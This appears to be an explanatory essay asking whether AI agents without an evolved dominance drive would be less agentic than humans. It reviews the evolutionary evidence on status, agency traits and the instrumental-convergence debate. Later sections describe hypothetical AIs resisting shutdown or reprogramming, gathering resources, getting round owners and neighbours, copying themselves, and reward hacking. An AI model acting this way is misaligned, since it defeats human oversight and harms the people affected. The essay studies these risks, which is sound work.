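# Would AI agents that never evolved to seek dominance be less agentic than humans?

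## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as humans or better across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Researchers who study its risks have long asked whether such a system would try to gain power over people. One partly reassuring argument is that humans descend from ancestors who benefited from status and influence but AI systems do not, so an AI might match the best scientists and mathematicians and still have little drive to gather power over years or decades. The question is whether, as this argument suggests, AI agents that never evolved to seek dominance would be less agentic than humans, in the sense of pursuing goals to a lesser degree.

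*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a recent, full statement of the argument. It traces wars, coups and the pursuit of wealth to an instinct for dominance that arose from competition over resources. Heylighen argues that AI systems are selected for being useful to their users, which if anything makes them submissive. The argument has the following steps.

1. Human ambition is largely a product of natural selection. Ancestors who gained rank and influence left more descendants, and people today inherit the motives and skills that helped them.
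2. The training that produces early AGIs exerts little of that selection pressure, a term that covers any feature of evolution or training that makes some traits likelier to persist than others.
3. Traits that nothing selects for do not appear, or appear only weakly.
4. The first AGIs would therefore have less of whatever competition for rank gave to humans.

Each step of the argument is a matter of degree, so the conclusion is comparative. It also covers only the first AGIs, because developers could later train systems under conditions much closer to those of human evolution. The claim that traits stay weak if they weren't selected for is the easiest to doubt, because selection often produces abilities as by-products. For example, some people can prove theorems even though this ability didn't help their ancestors have more children.

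Writers on the subject often conflate three conclusions about AGIs: that they would have less desire for power, less skill at gaining it, and less agency overall. A system could be skilled at gaining power without wanting it. It would write an excellent plan for a hostile takeover if a user asked, but would never start a takeover unprompted. Another system might seek influence but misread its rivals and fail to hold a coalition together. Low agency is a broader deficit, because an agent that cannot keep a plan going for a month will do badly at running a laboratory as well as at seizing a government.

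The premises do not support these conclusions equally. Competition for rank most directly explains why people want rank, and it plausibly explains much of human social skill. It explains planning and persistence less well, because foraging, toolmaking and raising children also require them, and because a developer can train an AI on long tasks that involve no rivals. An argument from dominance to "less agentic" therefore requires a further premise that the pressures behind human ambition also produced much of human agency.

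### Dominance, prestige and the drive for rank

Evolutionary anthropologists use "dominance" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. In *Dominance in Humans* (2022), Zeng, Cheng and Henrich define it as rank that individuals hold through force or threat, so that others yield out of fear. Prestige is rank that others grant freely because they value someone's skill or knowledge. Henrich and Gil-White drew this distinction in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) and argued that people defer to skilled individuals to stay close to them and learn from them.

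Zeng and colleagues stress that dominance in this sense is a relation between individuals. A dominance drive, by contrast, is a motive to gain rank or power for its own sake, whether or not it serves another goal. *Social dominance and multiple dimensions of psychopathology* makes a similar distinction between the desire for rank, the strategies people use to pursue it, and the rank they end up with.

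Humans may not have a dominance drive in this pure form. *Cheating at the Top*, which links dominance to dishonesty, found that dominant people pursued personal advantage even when they faced no competition. They may therefore seek power mainly for the resources and freedom from constraint it brings. If so, part of what looks like an evolved appetite for power is a means to other goals, and an AI pursuing other goals could behave similarly without that appetite.

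### Six traits of agency

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adopts none of the existing definitions and characterises agents loosely by properties such as goal-directedness and long-term planning. Comparing AI agents with humans requires a more detailed account. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo breaks agency into six traits, each a spectrum, and offers the list as a starting point rather than a complete definition.

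*Self-awareness* means that a system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A physics model trained only on third-person data could represent the world very accurately without representing itself or its outputs.

*Planning* means considering a wide range of courses of action, including long ones. A question-answering system that only considers plans of the form "solve this subproblem, then that one" does little planning, however hard the subproblems are.

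Here, *consequentialism* means choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes, not the moral theory of the same name. A spam filter that deletes every message containing a banned word is not consequentialist, because it applies the rule whether or not the deletion does any good.

*Scale* is how sensitive a system's choices are to effects far away or far in the future. Ngo illustrates its absence with a person who wants a coffee. Ordering ten coffees might raise the chance that one arrives by 1%, but people do not normally think of the goal as "ensure coffee with the greatest possible probability". An AI that ran a factory brilliantly would still score low on scale if its goal extended only to that factory's output.

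*Coherence* means that a system is unified behind the single plan it judges best. A group of AI agents would lack coherence if developers had trained its members to compete with one another, even if each member were coherent.

*Flexibility* means adapting plans as circumstances change. The standard example of inflexibility is the digger wasp *Sphex*, though some of these wasps do adapt. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of its burrow while it goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches in the meantime, the wasp drags it back and inspects again. In 1879, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported forty repetitions. But Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, points out that Fabre also found a colony whose wasps dropped the routine after a few trials and pulled the cricket straight in. A clearer example would be a program that carries out plans from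 other programs and cannot revise them.

Later schemes divide agency differently. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats goal complexity as the crucial property, on the grounds that more capable agents can form or pursue more complex goals, for instance by breaking them into a hierarchy of smaller ones. For the present question, that measure would miss differences in scale, since proving a deep theorem is a very complex goal with almost no scale in Ngo's sense.

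Ngo thinks that a calculator probably has none of the traits, and that a GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it reroutes drivers around congestion. He considers most animals self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. The table extends these ratings with rough judgements.

| Trait | Calculator | Route planner | Dog | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | None | Slight at most | Partial: understands its body as an obstacle | High |
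| Planning | None | Compares many routes, and nothing but routes | Short plans | High, though people often copy what others do |
| Consequentialism | None | Limited: picks the fastest route | Partial | High, within limits from rules and habits |
| Scale | None | One journey | Seconds to minutes, in tests of waiting | Up to the whole world and centuries ahead, in some people |
| Coherence | None | Trivial: one objective with nothing to conflict with it | Moderate | Moderate: inner conflict and changing goals |
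| Flexibility | None | Reroutes when traffic changes | Moderate | High |

Experiments support some of the entries for dogs. Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, asked 32 dogs to hand their owner an object while standing on a small mat. When the object was attached to the mat, so that a dog's own weight held it down, the dogs stepped off more often and sooner than when the object was attached to the ground. In a test of patience, reported in *Reward type and behavioural patterns predict dogs’ success*, half of the dogs waited no more than 10 seconds for better food, although one waited 15 minutes. *Dogs wait longer for better rewards than wolves* compares that result with an earlier study in which dogs waited up to 18 minutes after lengthy training. The two studies differed in other ways too, but a low score may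 reflect how much training an animal had rather than a fixed limit.

Humans are not at the top of every dimension of agency either. People follow rules regardless of outcome, act from habit and change their minds about what they want. An AI could fall below the human level on scale but exceed it on planning or coherence. Calling that AI "more agentic" or "less agentic" overall would hide these differences.

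### Three ways an AI might end up with power

Ngo distinguishes three ways AI systems might come to hold power. They might seek it for its own sake, seek it as a means to something else, or gain it without aiming at it, for example because people hand it over.

The evolutionary argument applies most directly to seeking power for its own sake, which is the machine counterpart of a dominance drive. An AI with this goal need not be highly agentic, because it could pursue power while lacking many of the six traits.

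The argument that AI agents would seek power as a means to their goals rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek to stay in operation and gain resources because both help with most goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain. More resources and fewer constraints would help it do the job, just as they would help a system that was curing cancer or managing traffic. This reasoning doesn't assume a human-like wish to dominate, so an AI without one could still seek power, though low agency might prevent it from doing so. Ngo thinks instrumental convergence leads to dangerous behaviour only in agents whose goals are large-scale enough to benefit from power, and which pursue it even when that leads to extreme outcomes. The content of the goal also matters, since a highly agentic AI that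 aimed to remain subordinate to humans might never seek influence.

People can give an AI power even if it has no drive for dominance and little agency. Ngo describes an agent that was designed to accumulate power but does not have power as its own goal, such as one that trades stocks very well without understanding how its trading affects society. Insects similarly sustain complex societies through instincts whose purpose they do not understand. People may also defer to AI. Heylighen notes that more and more people rely on its advice, and a user who follows that advice because the system knows more is granting it something close to prestige.

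### How evolution and training shape behaviour

Natural selection works on whole organisms. Those with inherited traits that help them survive and reproduce leave more descendants, so over many generations these traits become more common and traits that hinder this disappear. Animals have evolved inner stand-ins for selection, as Heylighen explains. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The animal does this without calculating its reproductive prospects. A drive for rank would be another stand-in. The models that Zeng and colleagues review predict selection for traits that help animals compete for rank where high-ranking animals get more of the resources.

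A language model starts as a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how, when the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually followed, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

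Over vast amounts of text, these adjustments keep internal structure that improves prediction, which can include a detailed representation of how ambitious people think and talk. They do not support structure that does not help, such as a tendency to influence events. That tendency would not lower the penalty, because the text already exists and the model's output cannot change what comes next in it.

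In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn reward. The reward may depend on how much people like an answer or on whether a piece of code passes a program's checks. Heylighen compares this process to the trial and error of evolution, with successful responses becoming more likely and unsuccessful ones fading. But natural selection acts through the deaths and offspring of individuals, while reinforcement learning changes a network that doesn't need to reproduce or have rivals. Training reinforces whatever behaviour led to reward, including exploiting loopholes that earn reward without achieving what the designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. If the tasks require long plans, training will reinforce planning, and if gathering resources increases reward, it will reinforce that too.

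The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training, meaning work on the model after pretraining, and from extra computing power at the time of use. Reinforcement learning is a large part of post-training. The premise that AI training lacks the relevant pressures is therefore more plausible for a model that has only learned to predict text than for one that has also been trained on long tasks with rewards. The resulting systems also have an unusual skill profile, which is the pattern of what a mind is good and bad at compared with the human pattern. The report calls their capabilities "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks, so a system's skill in mathematics is weak evidence that it is skilled in politics.

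Training also leaves open how a system will behave in situations unlike the ones it was trained on, which is the problem of generalisation. Ngo describes an AI that developers reward every time it solves a mathematics problem, but that never has a chance during training to seize more resources. It might acquire the goal of solving problems by thinking about them, or the goal of solving them by any means possible. Both goals produce the same behaviour in training and earn the same reward. They lead to different behaviour only when the AI gets an opportunity to take resources that would help it solve problems.

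## What human evolution selected for

The evolutionary argument starts from the premise that natural selection made people ambitious. For that to be true, people who gained rank must have left more descendants than others, and the traits that led them to seek it must have been partly heritable.

### Rank and reproduction

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) tested the first condition by pooling 288 statistical results from 46 studies. It left out industrial societies because contraception and modern medicine obscure the link between status and family size. The measures of status were physical formidability, hunting skill, wealth and political influence, and the measures of reproductive success included the number of wives, births and surviving children. The overall correlation was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relation and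 1 a perfect one.

| Group | Effect of male status | 95% interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.32 | 64 |
| Gardeners with simple tools | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 | 108 |
| Farmers with ploughs and draught animals | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.34 | 101 |
| Herders | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.44 | 15 |
| Other primates (mating success only) | 0.80 | 0.43 to 1.19 | 53 |

The figures in the table are transformed correlations, which can exceed 1. The link in humans is clear but much weaker than in other primates. The comparison is slightly unfair because the primate figure covers only mating success, but on that measure alone the human estimate was still only 0.20 in societies where men could have several wives and 0.13 where they could not.

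Even a weak correlation between a trait and number of children can change the trait greatly over many generations. In quantitative genetics, a trait's average shifts each generation by its heritability multiplied by the strength of selection. Suppose that 30% of the variation in a status-winning trait is heritable, that the trait correlates with men's number of children at 0.19, and that the standard deviation in number of children is 70% of the average. The trait would rise by 0.3 × 0.19 × 0.7, or about 0.04 standard deviations per generation, and by half of that if only men benefited from it. At the lower rate, it would rise by two standard deviations in a hundred generations. These inputs are only illustrative, and costs such as injury would slow the change, but a correlation of 0.19 is enough for selection to change the trait substantially.

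It is less clear that selection acted on the desire for rank. A man who was strong, wealthy or good at hunting might raise more children without caring what anyone thought of him. Von Rueden and Jaeggi infer that selection favoured traits that help men gain status, including the motivation to seek it, but their data cannot separate that motivation from the other traits. They also suggest that people may have evolved to adjust their behaviour to their own strength or intelligence. If so, humans inherited a tendency to seek rank when they were likely to get it, rather than a constant desire for it.

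The table is also evidence against the idea that ambition brought no advantage before farming, because status mattered about as much among foragers as among farmers. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* similarly reports that inequality in reproduction across 90 human populations varied little with how people obtained their food.

### Force and admiration

Either dominance or prestige could produce these results. *Why Do Men Seek Status?* (2011) measured them separately among the Tsimane, a small-scale Amazonian society in Bolivia. Men who were more likely to win a fight had more children within marriage than other men their age. So did men with more influence in the community, but the influential men also had fewer of their children die.

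*The evolution of prestige* argues that learners deferred to skilled people in exchange for access to them, so being worth copying became valuable in itself. Dominance is common among primates, but *By Reverence, Not Fear* describes evidence of prestige in nonhuman species as "virtually non-existent". Much of human status-seeking may therefore have evolved through competition to be worth learning from.

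Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, tested whether both routes work within the same group. They put 191 students into 36 same-sex groups of strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. The group then spent 20 minutes agreeing on a joint ranking, and afterwards members rated how much they feared and admired each other. The researchers measured a person's actual influence by how closely the group's ranking matched that person's private one.

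Ratings of dominance correlated at 0.68 with perceived influence, and ratings of prestige at 0.57, but each correlated at only 0.17 with actual influence. Dominance and prestige therefore both led to a reputation for influence but had little effect on what groups decided. Members liked the people they admired, while dominance had almost no relation to liking. The study also provides little evidence about rule by force, because the average dominance rating was 2.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, so few of these students probably frightened anyone much.

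A steep hierarchy can also form without anyone trying to climb it. In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) simulated people who sometimes copy a belief from someone else. Ignoring distance, the chance of copying a person is proportional to (1 + P)^s, where P is the prestige that person has gained from being copied and s is how sensitive people are to prestige. If s is 0, everyone is equally likely to be copied. When s is above about 1.25, small leads grow until a few individuals have most of the influence.

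To measure s in real people, they put 800 online participants into groups of ten and asked them to judge whether a display contained more blue or yellow dots. After ten solo trials, each participant also chose a group member to copy, based on how accurate the others had been recently and how often they had been copied. The estimate of s was 2.76, a value at which doubling 1 + P in the simulation makes someone nearly seven times as likely to be copied. Participants relied mostly on prestige when they had little information about accuracy, and mostly on accuracy when they had more. Judging dots is very different from politics, but the experiment shows that unequal influence is poor evidence of a widespread wish to rule.

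### What twins and genomes reveal

The second condition is that the tendency to seek rank is partly heritable. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that genetic differences account for. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. The standard estimate is twice the difference between the two groups' correlations on the trait. If identical twins correlate at 0.40 and fraternal twins at 0.25, heritability is 2 × (0.40 − 0.25), or 0.30.

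*The determinants of leadership role occupancy* (Arvey, Rotundo and colleagues, 2006) applied this method to 119 identical and 94 fraternal pairs of male twins from Minnesota, aged about 37. The men reported the managerial posts they had held and their leadership roles in professional associations. Genetic differences accounted for 30% of the variation in these roles, and the genes involved overlapped with those behind two personality traits, achievement and social potency (roughly, enjoying leading and persuading people). *Developmental and genetic determinants of leadership role occupancy among women* (2007) found a figure of 32% for female twins.

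Estimates made directly from people's DNA are lower. *Genetics, leadership position, and well-being* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that common genetic variants explained 3–9% of the variation in who held a leadership position among 248,640 people in the UK. In a separate sample, age and sex together with a score combining these variants explained only 0.04 percentage points more of the variation in leadership than age and sex alone. Rare variants and interactions between genes may explain part of the gap between the two methods.

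Twins' influence on each other may account for some of the rest. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, studied the earnings of 44,500 pairs of American twins. Genes seemed to explain 21% of the variation in whether people worked for high-paying firms. Excluding pairs who had worked for the same firm reduced the estimate to 7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Twins who follow each other into management could inflate estimates of how heritable leadership is in the same way.

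Heritability is also a poor guide to whether humans share a drive, because it measures how much of the variation between people is due to genetic differences. Genes give almost everyone two legs, but the number of legs people have has low heritability because most of the variation comes from accidents and disease. A universal desire for rank could likewise have low heritability. The twin studies do suggest that selection has had heritable differences to act on, though some of those differences are in intelligence and sociability more than ambition.

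### Differences between men and women

If selection created a drive for dominance, the drive should be strongest where dominance most increased reproductive success. *Evolved but Not Fixed* argues that contests of force favoured men, who are stronger on average and whose reproductive success varied more, since a powerful man could have children with several women. Men hold more positions of authority than women. In the UK data Song and colleagues used, 22.6% of men and 12.4% of women were leaders.

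A gap in the positions men and women hold may reflect opportunity as well as motive. *Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?* compared average differences between men and women with the results of experiments that gave some participants power over others. The two matched closely. People who had just been given power tended to differ from those without it in the same ways that men differ from women. Some apparently innate differences may therefore result from men's greater power.

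Culture can even reverse a sex difference in competitiveness. In a 2009 experiment, Gneezy, Leonard and List paid people to throw tennis balls into a bucket and let them choose between a fixed rate per success and a higher rate paid only if they beat an opponent. Among the patriarchal Maasai of Tanzania, 50% of men and 26% of women chose to compete. Among the Khasi of India, who trace descent and pass on property through women, 54% of women and 39% of men did. The result makes it harder to defend the idea of a fixed sex difference in ambition, although choosing to compete at throwing balls is not the same as wanting to dominate people.

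Women's rivalry may also be harder to observe. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* describes competition for status among Tsimane women as less overt than men's but equally important. The evidence is therefore consistent with men having a stronger drive for dominance on average, but it does not show how much of the difference is due to evolution.

### Restraint, deference and autonomy

Many foraging societies have no rulers, and anthropologists disagree about the reason. Boehm argued in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) that members deliberately keep it that way. In a survey of 48 societies, he found that followers used criticism, ridicule and disobedience against people who tried to give orders, and killed some of the worst offenders. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers jointly dominate their leaders. In a passage reproduced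 in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, Boehm traces this behavior to a dislike of being dominated, which one might call "love of autonomy".

This evidence partly supports the idea of a dominance drive, since people would not need to police bullies if nobody tried to bully. But it also shows that the drive did not always benefit those who had it. If coalitions humiliated or killed the most domineering men over thousands of generations, selection would have favoured self-control and a sense of when to back down. Morgan and colleagues doubt that early humans were as equal as Boehm believed, but they expect hierarchies that arise through voluntary deference.

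In laboratory research reported in *The origins of deference* (2012), Anderson, Willer and colleagues found that people generally wanted respect but differed widely in the rank they wanted, and many chose a middle or low one. Those who thought they contributed less to the group preferred lower positions, partly because they believed others expected it of them. This fits the suggestion that people adjust their ambitions to their prospects. In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth later objected that such preferences may reflect the rank people feel obliged to accept rather than the rank they want. They found that people want more respect and deference than others receive.

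People who seek power may want it mainly to avoid being controlled. Lammers, Stoker and colleagues tested this in nine studies, published in 2016 as *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* People who associated power with autonomy wanted more of it, while associating it with influence over others did not predict the desire for power. Gaining autonomy, unlike gaining influence, also reduced that desire. People may not always report their motives accurately, but these results suggest that much of the human desire for power would disappear if people felt safe from interference.

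Evolution also supplied motives that compete with ambition. In a 2006 experiment by Warneken and Tomasello, 22 of 24 infants aged 18 months helped an adult stranger at least once without reward, for example by picking up an object the adult had dropped. Slightly older children respect rank but not bullying. UCI News' *Infants 10 to 16 months old prefer those who yield in conflicts* describes an experiment in which toddlers watched two puppets block each other's path. When one puppet gave way, 20 of 23 toddlers favoured the winner, but when the winner knocked the other aside, 18 toddlers reached for the victim.

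Norms extend such reactions to whole communities. In later work on the origins of morality, Boehm proposed that bullying was the first behaviour humans condemned as a group, once they had the language to define and track offences. Human ambition therefore developed alongside sympathy and a willingness to enforce rules, and a person's behaviour depends on the balance among the three.

### Did social scheming produce human intelligence?

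A link between ambition and agency as a whole would be more plausible if rivalry had made humans intelligent. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates need high intelligence mainly to deal with one another. Byrne and Whiten developed the idea in *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), which collected evidence of deception and shifting alliances among primates. Under this hypothesis, an animal that can predict its rivals gains rank and has more offspring, so the next generation faces cleverer rivals and needs even more intelligence. Planning and self-awareness might then have begun as tools for political competition.

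The best-known support came from Robin Dunbar, who reported in 1992 that primates living in larger groups had a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain involved in complex thought. But DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) examined more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size or other social measures did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because fruit is harder to find and extract.

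González-Forero and Gardner (2018) built a mathematical model of how much energy a growing human should put into brain tissue. They varied the mix of problems the brain had to solve and looked for the mix that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies. The best fit was 60% ecological problems such as finding food, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals, which is central to the scheming hypothesis, contributed almost nothing. The result depends on the model's assumptions about energy and learning, so it cannot rule the hypothesis out.

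Another explanation is that humans evolved to learn from each other. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and causes, but the children were much better at copying solutions, communicating and understanding intentions. Those skills help at least as much with teaching and teamwork as with scheming. On present evidence, competition for rank probably sharpened human social skills without being the main source of human planning.

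### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence and dominance do not go together in other animals. They gave elephants and orangutans as examples and suggested that seeking dominance is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence.

Zador and LeCun are correct that female Asian elephants lack clear dominance hierarchies. De Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer (2017) compared wild female Asian elephants in Sri Lanka with African savannah elephants in Kenya. The Asian elephants had few contests and no clear ranking, while the African elephants had a well-defined order in which older females outranked younger ones. The Asian elephants also moved between loose, changing groups, so they don't typically live in the "tightly cooperative" groups that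 Zador and LeCun describe.

As the essay says, orangutans live largely alone, and adult males fight over females. Serious conflict between females is rare, but Marzec and colleagues (2016) described an attack in Borneo in which a young female and a male companion fatally injured an older female. These cases support the narrower conclusion that a species can be highly intelligent without a steep hierarchy. They also suggest that hierarchy depends on circumstances, since it differs so much between two similar kinds of elephant.

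The claim about testosterone is weaker. Female spotted hyenas outrank most males even though they generally have less testosterone than adult males that have joined from other clans. Vullioud and colleagues (2019) found that in encounters between two hyenas, the one that could expect more support from others usually won. Testosterone does affect people's behaviour, but not simply by making them aggressive. When Dreher and colleagues (2016) gave it to young men in a bargaining game, the men punished unfair offers more severely and rewarded generous ones more. This is consistent with the hormone promoting whatever behaviour wins status in a given setting.

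### Evolved drives and very long plans

We can directly separate the drive for power from reasoning about its uses by testing whether people still want power when it has no practical benefit. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had participants either keep control over a decision or delegate it to someone else. They found the point at which each participant was indifferent between the two options, then asked the same participant to value the payoffs of each as lotteries with no control attached. Most participants had kept control even when delegating would have given them a more valuable lottery, in effect paying for control itself.

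So some of the desire for power does not come from reasoning about its uses. But the participants may have valued making their own decisions more than commanding others, as Lammers and colleagues would predict. The evidence fits a mixture of an evolved concern for respect and autonomy, a desire to dominate that varies between people and situations, and a good deal of reasoning about what people can get with power, but it does not show precisely how much each contributes.

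Reasoning must play the larger part in plans that span centuries, because selection could not have favoured such plans directly. If a gene made someone work for a result 300 years away, the benefit would arrive about 12 generations later. The chance that a copy of the gene would pass down any single line of descent to that point is one in 2^12, or 1 in 4,096, so a plan to enrich one distant heir would almost never help a carrier. A plan that benefited all the founder's descendants would by then benefit much of the surrounding population, most of it without the gene. The founder would give up time and resources immediately, while the gene would gain almost no advantage over its alternatives.

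Some rulers did leave a genetic mark that lasted for centuries. Von Rueden and Jaeggi mention common Y chromosomes that researchers have traced to the lineages of rulers such as Genghis Khan. But such rulers gained their reproductive advantage within their own lifetimes, through access to many women, and their sons often inherited it. Selection could therefore favor a motive for conquest that led to more children within a few decades, whether or not the conqueror cared about the distant future.

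The longest human plans are therefore a by-product of selection for other things, as is the ability to prove theorems. People who found dynasties or endow universities are extending motives that evolved to serve shorter-term goals, such as care for their children and concern for their reputation. Language and abstract reasoning let them imagine a distant future, and institutions let others continue the work after they die.

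## 2001 to 2019: the first arguments that machines would have no wish to rule

If natural selection gave humans their ambition, a designed mind might have none. Yudkowsky (2001) developed this idea at nearly book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. "Friendly AI" was his term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them. He thought most writers worried about the wrong dangers because they imagined machines with human instincts.

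### Selfishness as an evolved trait

Yudkowsky argues that selection acts mainly on individuals, so evolved instincts centre on the individual who has them. A designer could leave out this focus on the self. Unlike a selfless human, such an AI would have no self-centred instincts to suppress, because a self-centred goal system is "something that's added, not something that's taken away".

His main example is retaliation. People who get punched feel the urge to hit back before they have thought about it. That urge depends on many parts that evolved together, and these would not appear in software by accident. An AI might still work out that hitting back would deter future attacks, but it would then hit back only when that served its goals. It also wouldn't have much reason to turn the calculation into an instinct. Human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so people need ready-made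 responses. A computer can repeat the reasoning each time in almost no time, and can notice when retaliation would be a mistake.

Yudkowsky uses an imaginary contest to explain why power corrupts people. Four equally able hunter-gatherers want to be chief. One admits to wanting the perks, and nobody supports him. Another makes the honest but weak promise to do as well as anyone else. A third makes grand promises she does not believe, but her tribe has evolved to detect lies. The fourth wins because he sincerely but wrongly believes he would be a far better chief than the others. Selection therefore favours people who seek power while honestly thinking they do so for everyone's good.

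Yudkowsky attributed the "innate, evolved tendency to abuse power" to human evolution and saw no reason to expect it in minds in general. He concluded that, if only humans are corruptible by power, a Friendly AI should advance to superintelligence at full speed and gain as much material power as it could. He was thus giving a reason to trust a well-designed AI with power, and he did not expect such an AI to avoid it.

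Yudkowsky also saw that an AI could seek power without any instinct for it. Some subgoals, which he called "convergent", help with so many goals that they would arise even if nobody designed them in. The most obvious is becoming more effective. Another is turning all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, which an AI might do if its only goal were to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproven conjecture about prime numbers. He made an exception for goals that nothing can undo once they are achieved, since the AI would then have no further reason to keep itself running. He did not think convergent subgoals were a fatal problem, because an AI that cared about people would reject any subgoal that harmed them.

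### A reason to seek power that needs no evolution

The opposing argument came to centre on convergent subgoals. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless their designers counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he says that without careful design, a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, steal resources, and break into other machines to copy itself.

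The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He objected to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He noted that most people have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

The reasoning applies to goals much more ordinary than proving theorems. Suppose a household robot's only goal is to keep a vegetable garden alive for as many years as possible.

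1. The robot predicts what would happen under each plan it considers and picks the plan that keeps the most plants alive.
2. If its owner switches it off for August, the plants will dry out. Plans in which it stays on therefore score higher.
3. If its owner reprograms it to mow the lawn, it will stop watering. The robot judges that future by its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.
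4. Better drought forecasts would save more plants, which gives it a reason to improve its own software.
5. A larger water tank, spare parts and money would protect the garden against more kinds of bad luck. Each addition helps less than the one before, but it still helps.
6. The neighbours want the same water, and the owner can reach the off switch. Nothing in the goal counts against harming them, so the robot has a reason to get round them whenever it can do so cheaply.

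The robot has no interest in rank and no fear of death, but the argument does assume that it has a good deal of agency. In terms of Ngo's six traits, the robot needs consequentialism and enough self-awareness to know that someone can switch it off. It must plan widely enough to consider interfering with the switch, and its goal must have enough scale for next year's harvest to matter. A garden timer that opens a valve at six every morning meets none of these conditions and would never resist being switched off.

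Coherence is a further assumption, and Omohundro tried to show that advanced systems would acquire it. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting fuel without ending up better off. A theorem in economics holds that agents can avoid this kind of loss only by acting as if they were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a single consistent measure of how good outcomes are. Omohundro thought that markets and natural selection tend to remove inconsistencies because competitors exploit them.

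Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to become more coherent than an evolved animal, even without rivals to exploit its inconsistencies. Competition corrects only the flaws that someone is currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI could look for all its flaws and remove them. Bostrom was more cautious, pointing out that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone ready to exploit them. Whether an AI would become highly coherent without competition therefore depends on whether it can improve itself and whether the improvement is worth the effort.

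In response to a version of the evolutionary argument, Bostrom held that a superintelligence would have reason to keep gathering resources even if it had no social world and already had enough computing power to run its own mind. With advanced technology, it could use extra matter and energy for almost any goal, including defending what it already had. He accepted that people accumulate much of their wealth for social reasons, such as status, mates and influence. He also allowed that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or whose equally powerful rivals already hold them.

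### Intelligence as a means

The psychologist Steven Pinker returned to the evolutionary argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He accused people who fear an AI takeover of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and that it does not determine what the goal is. Despots exist, in his account, because natural selection shaped circuits in the primate brain that respond to testosterone. Pinker found it telling that few of those predicting disaster imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate civilisation.

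In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), Pinker dismisses the robot uprising as a myth. Big Think reports the shortest version of the argument that uses women as its example: something can be highly intelligent without wanting to overthrow and dominate, and "it's called women".

Women are a good counterexample to the idea that intelligence always brings a wish to dominate, although research on status among the Tsimane suggests that Pinker exaggerates the contrast with men. But their example does little to refute instrumental convergence, because a person can seek power without a drive to dominate. A woman who runs a hospital may have no interest in ruling anyone and still fight for a larger budget so that she can treat more patients. Omohundro and Bostrom expected machines to seek power in the same way, without a dominance drive.

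In a 2015 essay, Steven Pinker considered an AI so good at one goal, such as commandeering energy, that it tramples on others, such as human safety. He argued that engineers would build in safeguards, as they do for table saws and cars, and that slow progress would leave plenty of time to correct mistakes. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected. The comparison with table saws is also weak, because a saw cannot look for a way around its guard. Still, commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a later exchange in which Pinker mocked the idea of a tool with "an alpha-male lust for domination", were a little unfair to complain that he did not seem to know about instrumental convergence.

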